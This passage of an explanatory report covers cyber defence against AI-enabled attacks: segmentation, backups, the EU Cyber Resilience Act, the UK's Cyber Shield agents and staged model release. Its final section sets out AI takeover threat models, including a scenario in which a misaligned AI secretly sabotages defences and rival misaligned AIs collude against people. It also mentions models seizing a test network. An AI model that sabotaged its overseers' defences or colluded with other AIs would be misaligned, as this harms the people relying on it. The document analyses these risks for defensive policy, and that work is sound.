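AI is also reducing the work needed to convert old code. In early 2026, the programmer Andreas Kling used AI tools to convert part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust. He produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks and estimated that the work would have taken several months by hand. In extensive tests, the new code produced exactly the same output as the old code. But an expert directed the conversion, and the tests already existed. A water company's home-made billing program may have no tests, and perhaps nobody remembers why it works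 as it does.

When one team converts a widely used program, it better protects many weak parts at once, because everyone who installs the new version benefits. But the new version doesn't reach a controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

### Limiting spread and keeping services running

Segmentation means dividing a network into separate parts, on the assumption that an intruder will get in somewhere. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and an intruder who controls one can reach them all. If the company divides them into 20 segments of 50, the intruder can reach only 50. If the barrier to each of the other segments has a one in ten chance of failing, the intruder can reach 145 machines on average, which is still about 85% fewer than without segmentation.

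Narrow permissions similarly limit what an attacker can do with a compromised account. Orion would have been less useful to the SolarWinds attackers if its permissions had been narrower. A worm that steals an npm token restricted to one package can use it to poison only that package.

Backups work only if they don't fail together with the live system. In 2017, the malicious program NotPetya wiped machines across the Danish shipping company Maersk. The company had backups of most of its servers, but not of the 150 or so that controlled who could log in to what. Those servers constantly copied their data to one another, which protected against the loss of any one but not against a program that attacked them all. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk used that copy to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

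Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, switched to manual operation after a cyberattack in 2019. Some plants kept producing with paper orders and staff who remembered how to work without computers, while others slowed down or stopped. The company restored its systems from backups and paid no ransom, but the attack still cost it roughly $70 million.

A manual mode is cheap to maintain while the people and hand controls are still there. If ten operators each practise for two days a month, that takes 240 working days a year, or about one full-time salary. Rebuilding the skill after the operators have retired costs much more. Segmentation is slower and more disruptive, because the owner first has to find out which machines need to communicate, and a wrong guess can stop production. Segmenting a large industrial site can take years.

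Segmented networks also need monitoring, because segmentation helps little if defenders don't use the time it gives them to respond. AISI's Zero Energy network had three separate account systems, but two models still took it over while nobody was monitoring it.

Containment restructures a single organisation's network so that the security of the whole network no longer depends on one weak machine. It does much less to reduce dependencies between organisations, such as the suppliers' dependence on JLR.

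### Minimum duties by law

In the earlier example based on Varian's model, a law requiring the manufacturer and the small supplier to buy 2.4 units of security each would raise the chance that the system works from 50% to 91%. It would also stop the supplier from free riding at the manufacturer's expense. When every seller has to meet the standard, careful sellers don't lose business to careless rivals, which is also the main argument for mandatory DNA screening.

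In the same example, the supplier would spend a further £1.7 million to gain about £0.8 million, while the manufacturer would gain about £6.5 million after its own costs. The law would make the two firms better off in total but leave the supplier worse off, unless the manufacturer paid more for the supplier's parts or shared the cost.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). So far, only its reporting duties apply to manufacturers. The other duties take effect in December 2027, as Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting*.

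| From | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or of a severe incident affecting its security |
| | send a fuller notification within 72 hours |
| | send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident |
| 11 December 2027 | release products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings |
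| | provide security updates for the product's expected life, normally at least five years |

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets the reporting deadlines. The platform for filing reports is live, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Manufacturers notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although Brombach describes the result as a public report. The response team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale.

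This reporting duty should help one defender's discovery protect others, but only when the manufacturer knows about the attack. It would not have required Volexity or Palo Alto Networks to report their suspicions about Orion, because neither company made the software. The duty also excludes flaws that no attacker is known to have used, so manufacturers need not report the thousands of such flaws that AI scans are finding.

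In 2023, more than 50 security specialists objected that the 24-hour rule would give many government agencies details of unfixed flaws. A spy or thief who got into the reporting system could learn about all of these flaws. The final law allows a response team to delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

The duties that start in 2027 are more relevant to the earlier cases. Secure default settings should reduce the number of devices that share a factory password, the weakness that led to so much damage at the Polish wind farms. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. That moves some of the work from volunteers to the companies that profit from the volunteers' programs. Companies that commit the most serious violations can be fined up to €15 million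 or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

Small firms will feel the fixed costs most. If testing and paperwork cost €50,000 per product, that is 5% of sales for a company that sells €1 million, but 0.005% for one that sells €1 billion. Some small firms may withdraw products from the EU. The law exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still meet the main security requirements.

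Volunteers who give away software without trying to make money from it are exempt. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects, known as stewards, have lighter duties and face no fines. They must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Lasse Collin would have had no new duties for XZ Utils, but companies that put it in their products would have had to check it.

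A product law takes a long time to affect the weakest equipment. Most of the 2027 duties cover only products that reach the market after the duties take effect, so a controller from 1998 can stay in use. A duty to issue updates also does not ensure that anyone installs them.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill focuses on operators of essential services and their suppliers. As introduced in November 2025, it would cover companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and regulators could designate even a small supplier as critical. British suppliers like Kojima could then face duties in proportion to the harm their failure would cause. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the bill had not yet become law in October. Ministers were considering additions, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

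Legal requirements in the United States are more scattered. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit a plan for fixing flaws before they can sell a new device. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. In January 2026, the White House budget office dropped a general requirement for the government's software suppliers to attest that they follow secure practices, and let each agency decide whether to require this.

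Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) that anyone whose equipment an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe should be liable for the harm. Like Varian's standard of care, this would give owners a reason to consider losses that fall on others. But a small clinic could never pay for a catastrophe, so liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt it would give it little more reason to take care. Regulators would probably have to require insurance as well.

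### Defence for those who cannot pay

Another way to strengthen the weakest part is for somebody else to pay for it. On 7 July 2026, the British government announced plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents, according to SecurityWeek. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would work on the defence. The system would first find vulnerabilities and threats and only later move towards automatic repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre Calls for Input*.

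The evidence so far comes from trials on the government's own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one in which teams used frontier models to search public government code, and Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* adds that they did this during a series of hackathons. According to the Cabinet Office, two pilots together helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. It is unclear how many of these an attacker could have used, but it is encouraging that the teams also fixed them, which they can do in government code without waiting for a volunteer in another country.

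Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, expects the full system to operate within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In the summer, the NCSC had not told CPO Magazine when implementation would begin. The magazine also quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, on an official finding that nearly a third of government computing is outdated and that half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded repair plan. Agents can find weaknesses in those systems, but replacing them still requires funding.

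By a rough calculation, finding small firms' security flaws could cost far less than fixing them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to take over AISI's test network. At that price, a government could test 100,000 small firms for about $17 million. If repairs averaged $5,000 per firm, they would cost $500 million. Subsidising scans but not repairs would mostly give small firms lists of problems they can't afford to fix. Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects already has this difficulty.

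Cyber Shield is also meant only for government networks and critical sectors such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. It wouldn't cover a small car-parts supplier unless the programme grew or a regulator designated the firm as critical.

If a national system's agents could change settings at hundreds of waterworks and hospitals, anyone who took control of the system could change them too, much as the SolarWinds attackers used Orion's permissions. To keep one breach from disrupting every site at once, the system's designers would have to limit each agent's permissions and let sites disconnect the agents. An agent that could only investigate and advise would be safer but would leave more work for sites with few staff.

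### Slowing attackers

Developers can also give selected defenders a new model before attackers get it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and later release a version with safeguards against misuse. This is called *staged release*. Governments could add limits on open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove.

The common objection is that this only gains time, because AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by just four to seven months. If half of the remaining users install a fix each month, fewer than 2% are still exposed after six months. But if plants install fixes only during a yearly shutdown, half of them are still exposed at that point.

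The objection is also weaker if the delay repeats with every generation of models. Defenders would then always search with models about six months ahead of those most attackers have, and could remove many flaws before attackers were able to find them. This advantage would shrink if criminals got past the safeguards or bought access from illegal resellers, as some already do.

Limits on open-weight models have larger drawbacks. A hospital may need a model that runs on its own machines to keep patients' records in the building, and independent researchers use open models to study how AI fails. A national ban would not bind developers abroad, and some of the most capable open models are Chinese. It is also hard to write a rule that stays accurate. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but *d/acc* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek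 trained a competitive model for $6 million.

Buterin would prefer a way to slow everyone at once in an emergency. Under his proposal, large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running, and nobody could authorise one chip without authorising them all. The scheme is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. It would need an international agreement and new chips, so it could not help against the attacks of 2026. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and they would be the first to ask for an exemption.

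None of these measures strengthens a weak part or makes it less important. They give owners longer to do both.

### Defending a society against far more capable AI

The proposals so far assume that the attackers are people using AI tools. Some researchers ask whether any such defence could work against an AI that is far more capable than people and *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

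Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a pessimistic answer in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. Byrnes argues that even if one careful developer builds an obedient AI, the world is still at risk because somebody less careful may later build one that nobody controls. The obedient AI may be unable to stop it, because destruction is easier than protection and because its owners will not let it do everything that defence requires.

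In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) state what they call the single domain theorem, which says that if an attacker can win in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, success in all the others does not save the defender. This is the weakest-link structure applied to kinds of attack. Suppose there are four domains and defenders hold each with 90% probability, independently. An attacker who needs to win only one domain succeeds 34% of the time, while an attacker who needs all four succeeds 0.01% of the time. The theorem is true by definition, so the dispute is about whether any single domain is enough for a takeover.

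They call their estimates for each domain speculative. They judge that biology currently favours attackers strongly and that computer security favours them moderately. They are unsure about persuasion, and they think the balance in physical defence depends on context. They recommend overlapping defences, so that one layer can catch what another misses, but conclude that the overall balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

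They also argue that the law restrains only one side. A misaligned AI can break into computers, steal money and hire people with it, while a defensive AI belongs to somebody who has to obey the law. If a security company runs it, it may have few powers outside its clients' machines, and if the police run it, they may have to wait until an attacker commits a crime in their territory. Obeying the law also has advantages for the defender, including public trust, open cooperation with the authorities and resources it doesn't have to hide. Governments could also widen the defender's powers, but this would somewhat reduce everyone's freedom.

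Buterin bases his case for defence on a different premise, that progress in AI strengthens both sides. He set it out most fully in July 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) republished the reply with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

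For disease, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, roughly enough to stop even measles, in which one case can infect 12 to 18 others. But this depends on nearly everybody taking part. If only half of transmission happens where the air is cleaner, the factor for cleaner air falls from 4 to 1.6 and the total falls to about 7, so measles would still spread.

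Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good enough tools will find every important flaw before they release a program. He accepts that a powerful tool for finding flaws would be dangerous if only attackers had it. He also expects flaws to remain in programs that don't matter for safety, and where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do. His evidence is a chart of falling error rates that he made with an AI research tool, which is a weak basis for a forecast. Android's record is better evidence, though it covers only one class of flaw.

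He argues that the risk of an attack partly failing could deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and much to lose, but he does not claim that defenders would win easily. His argument depends on three conditions: no single AI runs everybody's physical security, can break into all defences at once, or controls what people believe. To help meet the third, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that works for them and warns them of manipulation.

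Kokotajlo's main reply is that there may be no friendly second-strongest AI. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or defeat their rivals, and a misaligned AI would design the filters and sensors, which it could quietly do badly. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, and he doubts that a company could take the time to make its AI trustworthy while staying within three months of the leader.

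Others in the same discussion disagreed about how much a delay matters. Tom Davidson thought six months might be tolerable, because factories and other physical equipment take years to build. Those build times slow an attacker's production of robots, but also a defender's production of air filters. Lukas Finnveden warned that several rival AIs would offer no protection if all were misaligned, since they could cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by exposing the others in return for a reward, but nobody has evidence about how such AIs would bargain.

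The two sides therefore disagree about how far ahead the leading AI will be, whether anyone else's AI will be trustworthy, whether success in one domain is enough, and how quickly a society can install defences. There is current evidence on only some of these questions. The measured lag of open models is close to the six months that Kokotajlo fears, but it could widen if AI speeds up its own development. The evidence on installing defences favours the pessimists. Owners have taken years to replace cryptography and controllers even when good replacements existed, though they did not have the very capable AI that Buterin assumes.

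Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less about policy than about their forecasts. Buterin wants superintelligent AI to arrive later, and he supports transparency rules and a treaty on advanced hardware. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would allow better defences, and that it is risky to rely on one dominant AI or to dismiss open source. He prefers protecting potential victims to hunting attackers when possible, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. For the most powerful AI systems, he thinks the best protection is to make sure they are trustworthy in the first place.
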